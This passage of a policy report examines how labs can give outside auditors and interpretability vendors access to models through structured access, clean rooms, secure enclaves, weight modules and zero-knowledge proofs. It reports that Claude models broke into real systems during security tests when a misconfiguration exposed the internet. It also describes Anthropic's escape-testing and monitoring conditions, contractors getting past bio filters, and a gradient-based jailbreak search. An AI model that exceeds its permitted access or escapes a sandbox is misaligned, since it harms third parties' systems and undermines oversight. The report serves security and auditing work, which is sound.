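Both papers consider text from a compromised inference server. They are directly relevant to a vendor that supplies inference servers, because the lab can replay the answers on a trusted server that runs software from another source. If the vendor steers the model, the trusted server has to apply the same steering, or legitimate answers will look suspicious.

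Neither paper tests exported features or activations. A lab could recalculate a random sample of them on a trusted server, but small rounding differences would again leave room for hidden data. Rounding the values more coarsely before export would remove much of that room. The vendor can probably work with a feature strength of 5.3 instead of 5.2837.

### On-site work, clean rooms and remote interfaces

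A remote interface lets the vendor's staff work from their own offices. It suits short, repeated experiments that produce small outputs. Its main weakness is that an attacker can steal the vendor's login and use it from anywhere unless the lab also checks the device and location.

Vendor staff who work at the lab can use its computers and handle much larger recordings, because the data doesn't have to leave. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, background screening, accounts that deactivate automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. On-site staff may overhear conversations and learn about unrelated projects.

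A clean room restricts visitors further. It is a controlled room with the lab's own computers and no outside connection, and the lab's staff review everything that leaves it. A vendor could train a feature dictionary there on terabytes of activations and leave with a short report. Photographing the screen would be an impractical way to steal weights, because if each picture captured 5 kilobytes, copying 1 TB would take 200 million pictures. One picture could capture a training recipe, though, so a lab may still want visitors to leave their phones outside.

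Clean rooms take time to prepare and need lab staff to supervise them, which is a serious drawback when deadlines are short. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that labs follow common standards and appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, so that labs and evaluators spend less time negotiating.

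The three arrangements can be combined. A vendor could train a dictionary in a clean room and leave it on the lab's servers, then use a remote interface to request feature strengths. The vendor would have to bring its software into the lab, which may expose the vendor's trade secrets unless a secure enclave hides them.

### Who is responsible for each control

Hurel and colleagues' report for RUSI sorts its recommended controls by the harm they prevent. The table gives the main ones.

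| Harm | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Environments that block exports; enclaves; watermarked outputs | Session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments; interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Limits on competing use; no logging of outputs for distillation |
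| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits on attack testing; coordinated disclosure | Agreements on responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or task | Vetting of outsiders | Prompt reporting of dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Secure workspaces; tools that prevent data loss | Security training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
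| Stolen credentials | Hardware keys; minimum permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access; duty to report breaches |
| Lingering access | Automatic expiry | Regular checks of who has access; closing procedures | End dates; identification of unused accounts |

The procedural controls against capability reconstruction belong to the developer alone, like all the technical ones. Both sides share the rest.

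This division makes sense when the lab runs the model and the interface. It works less well when a vendor stores recordings or keys on its own machines, because the lab can't install hardware keys or isolate networks in another company's offices. In 2026, thieves stole an access key from Fireworks and used it to reach Cursor's data. The lab would need to make such a vendor responsible for technical controls too, and check that the vendor had applied them.

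"Joint" responsibility can also leave gaps. If both sides are supposed to review session logs, each may assume the other is doing it. The contract can avoid this by requiring one side to review the logs daily and the other to check those reviews every month.

### When the lab decides what an auditor may see

Under structured access, the lab controls the list of operations, the filter and the logs. This is reasonable for a debugging vendor, whom the lab has hired to find faults, but an outside auditor may be looking for something the lab would prefer to hide. The lab could refuse awkward experiments, run them on a safer version of the model, or read the auditor's requests and fix only the faults the auditor is testing for.

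The lab and the auditor can limit refusals by agreeing on the permitted operations before the audit starts. Hurel and colleagues recommend matching the access to the purpose of each evaluation. For example, an auditor testing whether a model conceals its reasoning could insist on reading and changing activations as well as seeing answers. The agreement could also let the auditor publish how many requests the lab refused and why, so that readers could judge how far to trust the audit.

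Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to keep access to a model version after the developer has replaced it. Other researchers could then repeat an audit, which would make it harder for the developer to publish only favourable results.

Ruling out a substituted model is harder. An auditor could send the same prompts to the audit interface and the public service and compare the answers statistically. Rinberg and colleagues describe tests of this kind, which researchers designed to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. A difference wouldn't prove cheating, since the public service may have extra filters or different instructions. If the answers matched, the auditor would still need evidence about which weights the server had loaded before concluding that the internals were the same.

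The auditor could keep its requests private if an independent organisation ran the gateway and held the logs, which the lab could open only after a suspected breach. Hurel and colleagues recommend that the lab review the auditor's queries for signs of theft, but under this arrangement the independent organisation would have to do so instead. It would also become another target for anyone trying to reach the model.

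## Secure enclaves: hiding weights from the vendor and tools from the lab

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a computer whose contents the computer's operator can't read. Running software in one is called confidential computing. Enclaves could solve two problems that structured access leaves open. A vendor could run its software next to a lab's model without showing the lab how the software works, and an auditor could get evidence of which weights the machine had loaded.

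### An enclave session step by step

For example, a lab might have an unreleased model, and a vendor might have a detector that reads the model's activations and estimates whether an answer is deceptive. The lab wants to keep the weights secret, and the vendor wants to keep the detector secret. The steps below combine the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) with the design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025).

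1. Build: The two sides agree on a program that loads a model and a tool, runs them and returns a result. Both can read its source code. Each side builds the program and checks that it gets exactly the same file as the other.
2. Measure: As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before starting it. The resulting measurement covers everything from the firmware, the machine's most basic software, to the agreed program.
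3. Attest: The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the public key and a random number that the lab or vendor has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. Release the keys: The lab has already put an encrypted copy of the model on the machine. Its key server checks the report, encrypts the model's decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The vendor does the same for its detector.
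5. Run: The enclave decrypts the model and the detector and runs the test prompts. The chip encrypts everything that the enclave holds in memory.
6. Sign the result: The enclave returns the agreed result, such as the detector's accuracy, with a signed statement that links it to hashes of the model, the detector and the prompts.
7. Erase: The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

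The measurement in step 2 works like a chain. If H is the hash function and m is the measurement so far, adding a layer gives

m′ = H(m, next layer).

Changing any layer changes every later value of m, so the lab only needs to compare the final value with the one it calculated from its own build.

The agreed program can't contain secrets, because people could easily find them by reverse-engineering it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn. The vendor's detector therefore has to arrive as encrypted data. This is easy for a sparse autoencoder, because anyone in the field could write its code and the vendor only needs to hide the numbers.

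If the vendor's code is secret too, the enclave that holds the lab's weights has to run code the lab can't read. Trask and colleagues deal with this by restricting what the hidden code can do. The vendor shows most of its program and blacks out the rest. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The lab can hide parts of its own inference code in the same way.

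This works for a detector written with standard PyTorch functions. It probably wouldn't work for something like Goodfire's modified SGLang server, because a short list of mathematical operations doesn't cover the server's data transfers. The vendor might have to show that code to the lab.

### What each side must still trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. It gives each chip the secret numbers used to derive its signing key, and it publishes the certificates that show a signature is genuine. The manufacturer's lowest-level firmware is also closed-source, so customers can't rebuild and check it. Trask and colleagues argue that this firmware is hard to use against one victim because it is the same for every customer.

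| Risk | Does the enclave prevent it? | What the two sides still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor copies the weights from memory | Yes | The chip's manufacturer and the company hosting the machine |
| The lab copies the vendor's tool from memory | Yes | The same two companies |
| The lab loads a different model from the one it sells | Only if the vendor knows the right hash | Evidence that links the hash to the public service |
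| The model already contains a backdoor | No | Separate tests of the model |
| The vendor's tool gives false results | No | Tests with known answers |
| An approved result contains hidden data | No | Limits on what leaves the enclave |
| The host switches the machine off | No | The contract |

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built and measured an early version of such a system at the University of Cambridge. Their design, published in June 2025, has six security goals:

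- the attestation identifies the exact weights and code of the model;
- each result belongs to an approved version of the audit;
- the weights and the audit data stay secret;
- anyone can rebuild the enclave's software, and the hashes of the software, model and audit are public;
- nothing from one session remains for the next;
- a user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The design assumes that attackers can intercept and alter network traffic. It also assumes that some have physical or administrator access and can copy the machine's memory, return it to an earlier state or exploit side channels (indirect clues such as timing). It isn't meant to stop attackers from making the system unavailable.

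The audit follows the session described above, and the enclave publishes the audit's result and attestation in a public log. To guard against the lab auditing one model and selling another, the public service also runs in an enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit, and a user could later show that statement to a regulator.

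Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on CPUs without a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered summarising news articles, answering MMLU's exam questions and responding to toxic messages.

| | Enclave on 4 CPU cores | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
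|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than a CPU machine without one, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown relative to a GPU came from running on a CPU. A 500-token answer took about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. The paper lists the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by its own prices that is the ratio for the CPU machine without an enclave, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

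The GPU ran the model at 16 bits per weight, which probably explains part of its higher accuracy. This difference matters for audits because the enclave tests the compressed model, while the lab may sell the full one. The design can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. They also suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that a false result would require breaking all of them. This makes the result more reliable but the weights less safe. If each of three kinds of enclave had an independent 2% chance of being broken, the chance that all three were broken would be

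0.02³ = 0.0008%,

but the chance that at least one was broken, and could leak the weights, would be

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

A lab would probably accept that extra risk only for a model it could afford to lose.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs have a confidential mode that works with an enclave on the CPU. The two chips agree on a key and encrypt the data passing between them. This blocks the attack that *CloakLM* describes, in which an attacker intercepts weights on their way to the GPU.

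Published figures for how much this mode slows a model vary widely. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia article for an overhead of less than 5%. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher overhead for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200. The overhead in tokens per second was 62.8% when the model handled one request at a time and 35.0% when it handled 64 together. The delay before the first token rose by 38.3% for inputs of 32 tokens but by only 11.2% for inputs of 1,024. These differences probably arise because each exchange between the chips adds a fixed delay, which matters less when the GPU does more work between exchanges.

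Interpretability jobs usually process many texts together, so they may fall at the low end of the overhead range. A 35% overhead would lengthen Goodfire's six-hour recording of Kimi K2 Thinking to eight or nine hours, which a vendor could easily accept. However, Schambach and colleagues measured ordinary inference, without saving activations, on a model that fits on one GPU.

They also found that encrypting a confidential virtual machine's memory doesn't keep out administrators of Kubernetes, a program many companies use to manage large groups of servers. These administrators can open a command line inside the virtual machine and read the data there. EnclaveX therefore releases decryption keys only to one attested program instead of the whole virtual machine, and it disables the functions that save copies of memory. Schambach and colleagues found that these protections barely affected speed.

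### Who holds the decryption key

Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in June 2025. The design keeps weights encrypted everywhere except inside the enclave, so the server that releases the decryption key is a very attractive target. The companies compare three places to put that server.

The cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use, but an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account can change the service's rules and decrypt the weights without an enclave. Running a key server on the lab's own machines avoids this, but the lab must then build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The lab can also run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. RAND requires this for SL4 and SL5, but it is difficult on some current enclaves because they have no permanent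 storage.

The design also calls for logs of every decryption. For especially dangerous models, the lab could keep the key server offline except when the enclave needs to load the weights.

Old versions of the enclave's program are another danger. If an engineer finds a flaw in version 1 and the lab moves to version 2, the key server must stop accepting version 1's measurement. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. If a vendor updated its tool every month, the lab would have to approve and withdraw twelve measurements a year.

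The build system needs protection too. Attackers could insert malicious code into the enclave's software during its build, as happened with SolarWinds' software, and the chip would then accurately attest to the altered code. The independent builds in step 1 would expose such a change.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design rather than a system in use, and they leave interpretability research out of scope. Work on production systems has since begun. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft is working on confidential inference with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic.

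### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, a free program that lets organisations run calculations on each other's data without seeing it. OpenMined ran its first enclave test with AI developers in 2024, working with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test, which used Nvidia H100 GPUs. Anthropic supplied a public model, GPT-2, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a biology dataset. The test showed that the steps worked, but it involved no secret weights or data.

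Google DeepMind announced a more realistic test on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the outside evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their prompts. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

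OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says these were the first evaluations to use enclaves to protect both sides' real secrets. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which one side starts and pays for the enclave. That side's only special power is to switch the enclave off. Each side can upload an imitation of its model or test so the other can write code to work with it. Both then upload the real material, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved.

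The pilots are encouraging for a vendor that wants to keep its test questions secret. They are weaker evidence that enclaves would work for interpretability tools, because the evaluators studied the model's answers and didn't read or change its activations. The pilots also relied on one company more than the term "double-blind" suggests, since Google owned both the model and the cloud that hosted it.

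In January 2026, before these pilots, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the two most demanding of their four audit levels were not yet feasible, and called for pilots to develop the methods. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Enclaves could help with one part of these audits by showing which model the auditor tested.

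### Results that carry secrets

The approved-operations list stops a vendor's hidden code from sending data out by itself, but the session still returns a result. A dishonest vendor could write the code to put part of the weights in that result, and the lab couldn't see how the code calculated it.

The risk depends on the size of the result. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. Copying a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would require 800 billion such scores. A 256-bit key would require only 26, so the enclave shouldn't hold any keys that the vendor's code can read. If the vendor wants to export activations or a trained feature dictionary, the lab needs an output budget, as it does under structured access.

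Information can leak to the lab in the same way. If the lab can get the detector's verdict on any prompt it chooses, it can use those verdicts to train an imitation of the detector. The vendor may therefore want to limit how many verdicts the lab gets, but a lab that buys a detector to monitor a public service will need millions.

### Finding faults without looking inside

If a vendor's detector crashes partway through a test, an engineer would normally pause the program and look through its memory for the bad value. Enclaves block this because it would also expose the weights. Some enclaves have a debug mode, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it lets an attacker watch everything inside, so the key server must never send real keys to an enclave in that mode.

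The vendor can find most faults beforehand by testing its tool on an open model or the lab's imitation, but not those that only the secret model causes, such as an activation much larger than any the vendor has seen. For those, the lab could let the enclave return one of 16 fixed error codes, which would reveal at most 4 bits per crash.

Exploratory interpretability work suffers more. A researcher may see a strange feature, look at the texts that activate it, change one word and run the model again, perhaps a hundred times a day. This becomes impossible if both sides must approve each new piece of code. Charnock and colleagues also note that enclaves require both sides to be online at the same time. The two sides could instead approve a general tool once and let the vendor change its settings, but the more the tool can do, the harder it is for the lab to predict what its results could reveal.

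An enclave also makes it harder to respond to an attack. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the enclave's program, the encryption that protects the weights also hides the intruder from the lab's security staff. Gekker and colleagues list this problem and the lack of suitable monitoring tools among the barriers to using enclaves in practice.

### Models too large for one chip

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight takes up 1,000, so it needs at least eight of these GPUs:

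8 × 141 = 1,128 GB.

The GPUs have to exchange activations constantly as the model runs. The lab has to attest all eight GPUs and protect the links between them, because one unprotected link could expose the data that passes over it.

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs couldn't yet be combined in this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between GPUs out of their design. The Gemini pilots a year later used cloud machines with a single H100 each. So none of these projects tested an enclave on a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.

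### Physical attacks on the memory

The chip encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in memory, but the memory modules are separate parts plugged into the circuit board. Someone with access to the machine can put a device called an interposer between a module and the board and record the encrypted data as it passes.

Encryption doesn't fully hide the data from such a device. According to SC Media, the Intel and AMD chips use a deterministic method, so the same value stored at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker can tell when a value repeats. If a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no", the attacker will see just two patterns and may soon work out which is which. Attackers can use such matches to build a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into the originals.

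In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use interposers. SecurityWeek reports that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the third, TEE.fail, in October. It works on the newer DDR5 and affects the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. Its interposer costs less than $1,000 to build.

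Most seriously, the researchers could extract the keys that chips use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that falsely identifies an ordinary program as the approved enclave. Because the report would contain the right measurement and a genuine signature, the lab's key server would send the decryption key to a machine whose operator can read everything. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also defeats attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the CPU's enclave.

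Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail didn't change its position that its enclaves don't protect against physical attacks of this kind. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues still wrote that enclaves aren't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, so a lab aiming for those levels has to guard the machine as well as encrypt its memory.

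Because enclaves are imperfect, it matters who hosts the machine. If the vendor hosts it, a dishonest employee could attack it to get the weights. If the lab hosts it, the vendor's tool is at risk instead. The lab usually has more to lose, so it will probably want to host the machine itself or choose a well-guarded data centre that belongs to neither side. It can also make its key server accept reports only from particular chips that it knows are in that building, so that a key extracted from a chip elsewhere is useless.

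The evaluators in the Gemini pilots had less protection against this kind of attack. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave. TEE.fail suggests that a host may be able to do it alone, and in the pilots the host was Google, whose model was being tested. There is no sign that Google tried, and it would have risked its reputation for a set of test prompts. A government testing a model with classified questions might still want the enclave hosted outside the developer's premises.

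### Secure weight modules

In their agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger kind of hardware, the secure weight module (SWM), which would store a model's weights and run the model inside one sealed device. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities and SWMs eighth.

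| | Enclave | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | General-purpose CPUs and GPUs | A device built only for running models |
| Software that could expose the weights | Operating system, drivers, libraries and the loading program | Almost none, because fixed circuits do the work |
| Permitted tasks | Any program that both sides approve | Running the model and perhaps a few other functions |
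| Defence against physical attack | Limited | A hardened case, with sensors that make the device erase its secrets |
| Availability | On sale now | Probably several years away |

Inside the SWM, one area of memory would hold the weights and another would hold inputs, activations and outputs. The weights could reach the calculating circuits only along fixed paths, and there would be no instruction for copying them out. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. Because the device would be much simpler than an ordinary GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties.

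The agenda suggests that an SWM should slow a model down by less than 10%. It cites estimates that developing a case that could resist the most capable states would take 18 months to four years. Designers would also have to decide who controls the keys. In today's enclaves, the hardware manufacturer usually does.

An SWM would protect weights better than an enclave, but it could make interpretability harder. The agenda's ideas for preventing leaks include returning only the most likely tokens, adding noise and withholding the chain of thought. A vendor could get activations only if the designers built that function into the hardware, and attackers could try to exploit each added function. The vendor also couldn't run its own secret program inside the device. The lab might therefore use SWMs for its public service and keep a smaller number of enclaves, in a guarded building, for interpretability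 and debugging.

Even a perfect SWM would not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs let a lab prove something about a calculation without relying on a chip's manufacturer. The lab first publishes a commitment c, a short value that fixes the weights w without revealing them. It then runs the model on an input x, gets the answer y and proves the statement

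"I know weights w that match c, and the model with weights w gives y for x."

Anyone can check the proof without learning w. The lab can combine many such statements to prove, for example, that the model answered 870 of 1,000 questions correctly. The proof doesn't show that the questions were good. It also doesn't show that the public service uses the same weights, which the lab would have to prove separately.

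The main obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as running the model, a one-hour benchmark would take about six weeks.

ServeGuard's proof for GPT-2, a model with about 124 million weights, took nine minutes. It covered only how the vendor had built an adapter, not any of the model's answers. A trillion-weight model is about 8,000 times as large, so if the time grew in proportion, the same proof would take more than seven weeks on the same equipment. Better methods and more computers could shorten this. Charnock and colleagues say that both these proofs and enclaves need to become more efficient for large calculations.

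Zero-knowledge proofs suit fixed tests because the lab has to turn the whole calculation into equations before it can prove anything. Engineers can do this once for a standard benchmark and reuse the work for every new version of the model. But an interpretability researcher changes the calculation after almost every result, and each change would need new equations and another slow proof.

The proofs also protect only the lab's secrets. The lab has to run the calculation itself, so the vendor would have to give it the detector and the test prompts. A vendor that wants to keep its tool secret still needs an enclave or its own machine. It could do its exploratory work there, then give the lab one small, fixed measurement to prove.

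## How labs weigh outside scrutiny against security

Structured access and enclaves make it safer for outsiders to examine a model's internals, but a lab still has to decide how much to let them see. With deeper access, outsiders can find faults they would otherwise miss, but they can also do more damage, as can anyone who breaks into their systems.

### The case for deep access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, is a major source of the argument against relying on a model's answers alone. Hurel and colleagues draw on it to explain the weaknesses of black-box tests. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer, because they don't know how it works inside.

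Gradients help testers search more inputs. For example, a tester might want to know whether adding some 20-token ending to a request would make a model explain how to write malware. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 20 × 100,000 = 2 million ways to change a single token in the ending. Without access to internals, the tester has to try them one at a time. With gradients, the tester can estimate all their effects together. If the list e represents the current token and e′ represents a replacement, the score of the harmful answer changes by about

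g · (e′ − e),

where g is the gradient of that score with respect to e. One backward pass through the model gives g for all 20 positions. The tester can then rank the 2 million changes, try the best few hundred, keep the one that works best and repeat. The estimates are rough, because replacing a token is a large change, but they narrow the search enormously.

Internals may also show what a model believed when it acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic wants to know whether the models realised the systems were real and carried on anyway, or talked themselves into believing that everything was simulated. The models' written reasoning may not settle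 this, so Anthropic is inspecting their internal states and rerunning the tests with small changes. It had not finished when it published the post on 31 August, so the case does not yet show that internals can provide the answer.

Charnock and colleagues, whose co-authors include Casper, expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability. They cite a 2025 study by Che and others in which testers who could see a model's internal state got more reliable results than they could from questions alone. Even a moderate improvement could matter. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability and that tests never raise false alarms. If a test misses the ability half the time, a model that passes still has a 5.3% chance of having it:

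(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

If a better test misses it only a fifth of the time, the chance falls to 2.2%.

Charnock and colleagues also expect fewer false positives, because testers with more time and information can rerun a surprising result before reporting it. This benefits the lab, which might otherwise delay a model that was safe to release.

### The security case and the charge of pretext

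Deep access also teaches outsiders how to defeat a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests and answers) learns things that would help an attacker. They consider leaks by testers unlikely and think labs can probably manage the risk. Hurel and colleagues are more worried and see a material risk that criminals or states will exploit outsiders' access.

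Labs can point to recent cases in which outsiders misused their access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from April 2026. A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological weapons requests. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring.

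A lab also has reasons to refuse access that are unrelated to theft. A tester might find a fault that delays a profitable release, or publish something embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily tell when a lab is using security as a pretext, because the details that would justify a refusal are often secret. The two motives are sometimes hard to separate. Charnock and colleagues include damage to a company's reputation if "concerning model behaviours became public" in their discussion of security risks, but making such behaviours public is also one of the main reasons to want outside testing.

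Labs have considerable control even over the tests they allow. Brundage and colleagues point out that access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

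Anthropic's August post contains the most detailed reply. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outsiders' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, wrote conditions for running them safely, and then let them resume. It paused its own tests too, though only briefly, and says it follows the same conditions. This suggests that a rule motivated by security should also bind the lab's own staff when they do the same work, and that the lab should be able to say how an outsider could satisfy it. The security argument is credible from a lab that won't send a vendor its weights but offers activations through an interface, and less so from one that refuses every arrangement, including work on its own premises.

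### What the labs now give outsiders

The time labs allow for testing varies widely. Charnock and colleagues found some cases with no access before release, some with less than a week, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some with more than 20 business days. Transluce's six-week project at OpenAI gives it about 30 business days. This is a clear improvement for one evaluator, but the project is a pilot and doesn't guarantee outsiders six weeks with each new model.

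The table compares some of the arrangements that the labs have made public. Because many contracts are private, it probably leaves some out.

| Lab | Outsiders | What they can examine | Time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, the UK AI Security Institute and cybersecurity testers | The model's behaviour, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sealed test environment and live monitoring for cybersecurity tests |
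| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Raw chains of thought and test records for Transluce; model internals for Goodfire | Six weeks for Transluce | For Transluce, OpenAI's own devices and approval of each person |
| Google DeepMind | AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A pilot | An enclave that hides the weights and the questions |
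| Meta | Anyone | All the weights of its Llama models, after release | Unlimited | Licence terms |

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire appears to allow the deepest access to a closed model. Google DeepMind's pilot protected the testers' questions better but let them see only a small model's answers. Meta's open releases allow more thorough study than any of these agreements because researchers can examine the weights without asking permission, but these releases don't help anyone find a fault before the model is released.

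Anthropic's record on outside testing in autumn 2026 is mixed. METR tested Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reports in the model's system card (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks) that METR's findings agreed with its own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. But the UK institute didn't get the more powerful Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep their next models from the institute.

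Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that the White House wanted US officials to check new models before the UK testers saw them. On 12 October, after negotiations between the two governments, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the UK testers would keep their early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Even a government's testers, with far more money than most evaluators, can therefore lose access for political reasons.

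#### Anthropic's conditions for testers

Anthropic's August conditions apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment can connect only to the model's API. The tester must keep the API keys outside the environment and check the setup before every evaluation. Before the real test, the tester asks the model to look for ways out of the environment and then try to escape, while people watch closely.

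The instructions to the model must state which systems it may attack. Anthropic wants these limits written as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no internet access may be false. During the test, an automated monitor reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its limits, the monitor stops the test and alerts a person.

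These conditions are designed to protect other people's systems from the model, and they do little to protect the weights, which such testers never receive. A vendor that ran a dangerous model on its own machines would need to follow these conditions and also guard the weights against theft.

In the same post, Anthropic says that to protect its own systems since April, it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. A vendor that now asks for permanent access to the weights is requesting a kind of access that Anthropic has been reducing among its own staff.

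### Keeping the work in-house

A lab can avoid most vendor risk by employing its own interpretability researchers. They can study unreleased models on the lab's machines, and the lab doesn't have to trust another company's hiring or computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its policy for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan to use interpretability in regular assessments of Claude's behavior.

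An in-house team is less able to convince people outside the lab. Its members depend on the lab for their salaries and often own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework". The team may also share its colleagues' blind spots, such as a belief that a particular training method couldn't have caused a fault.

Anthropic partly addresses this by having outsiders review its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, reviewers see nearly everything in the report, including most of what Anthropic removes from the public version. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct but may not reveal confidential details such as the model's architecture or size.

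This review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also request one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed an earlier report about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic (2025) described as a pilot for this kind of accountability.

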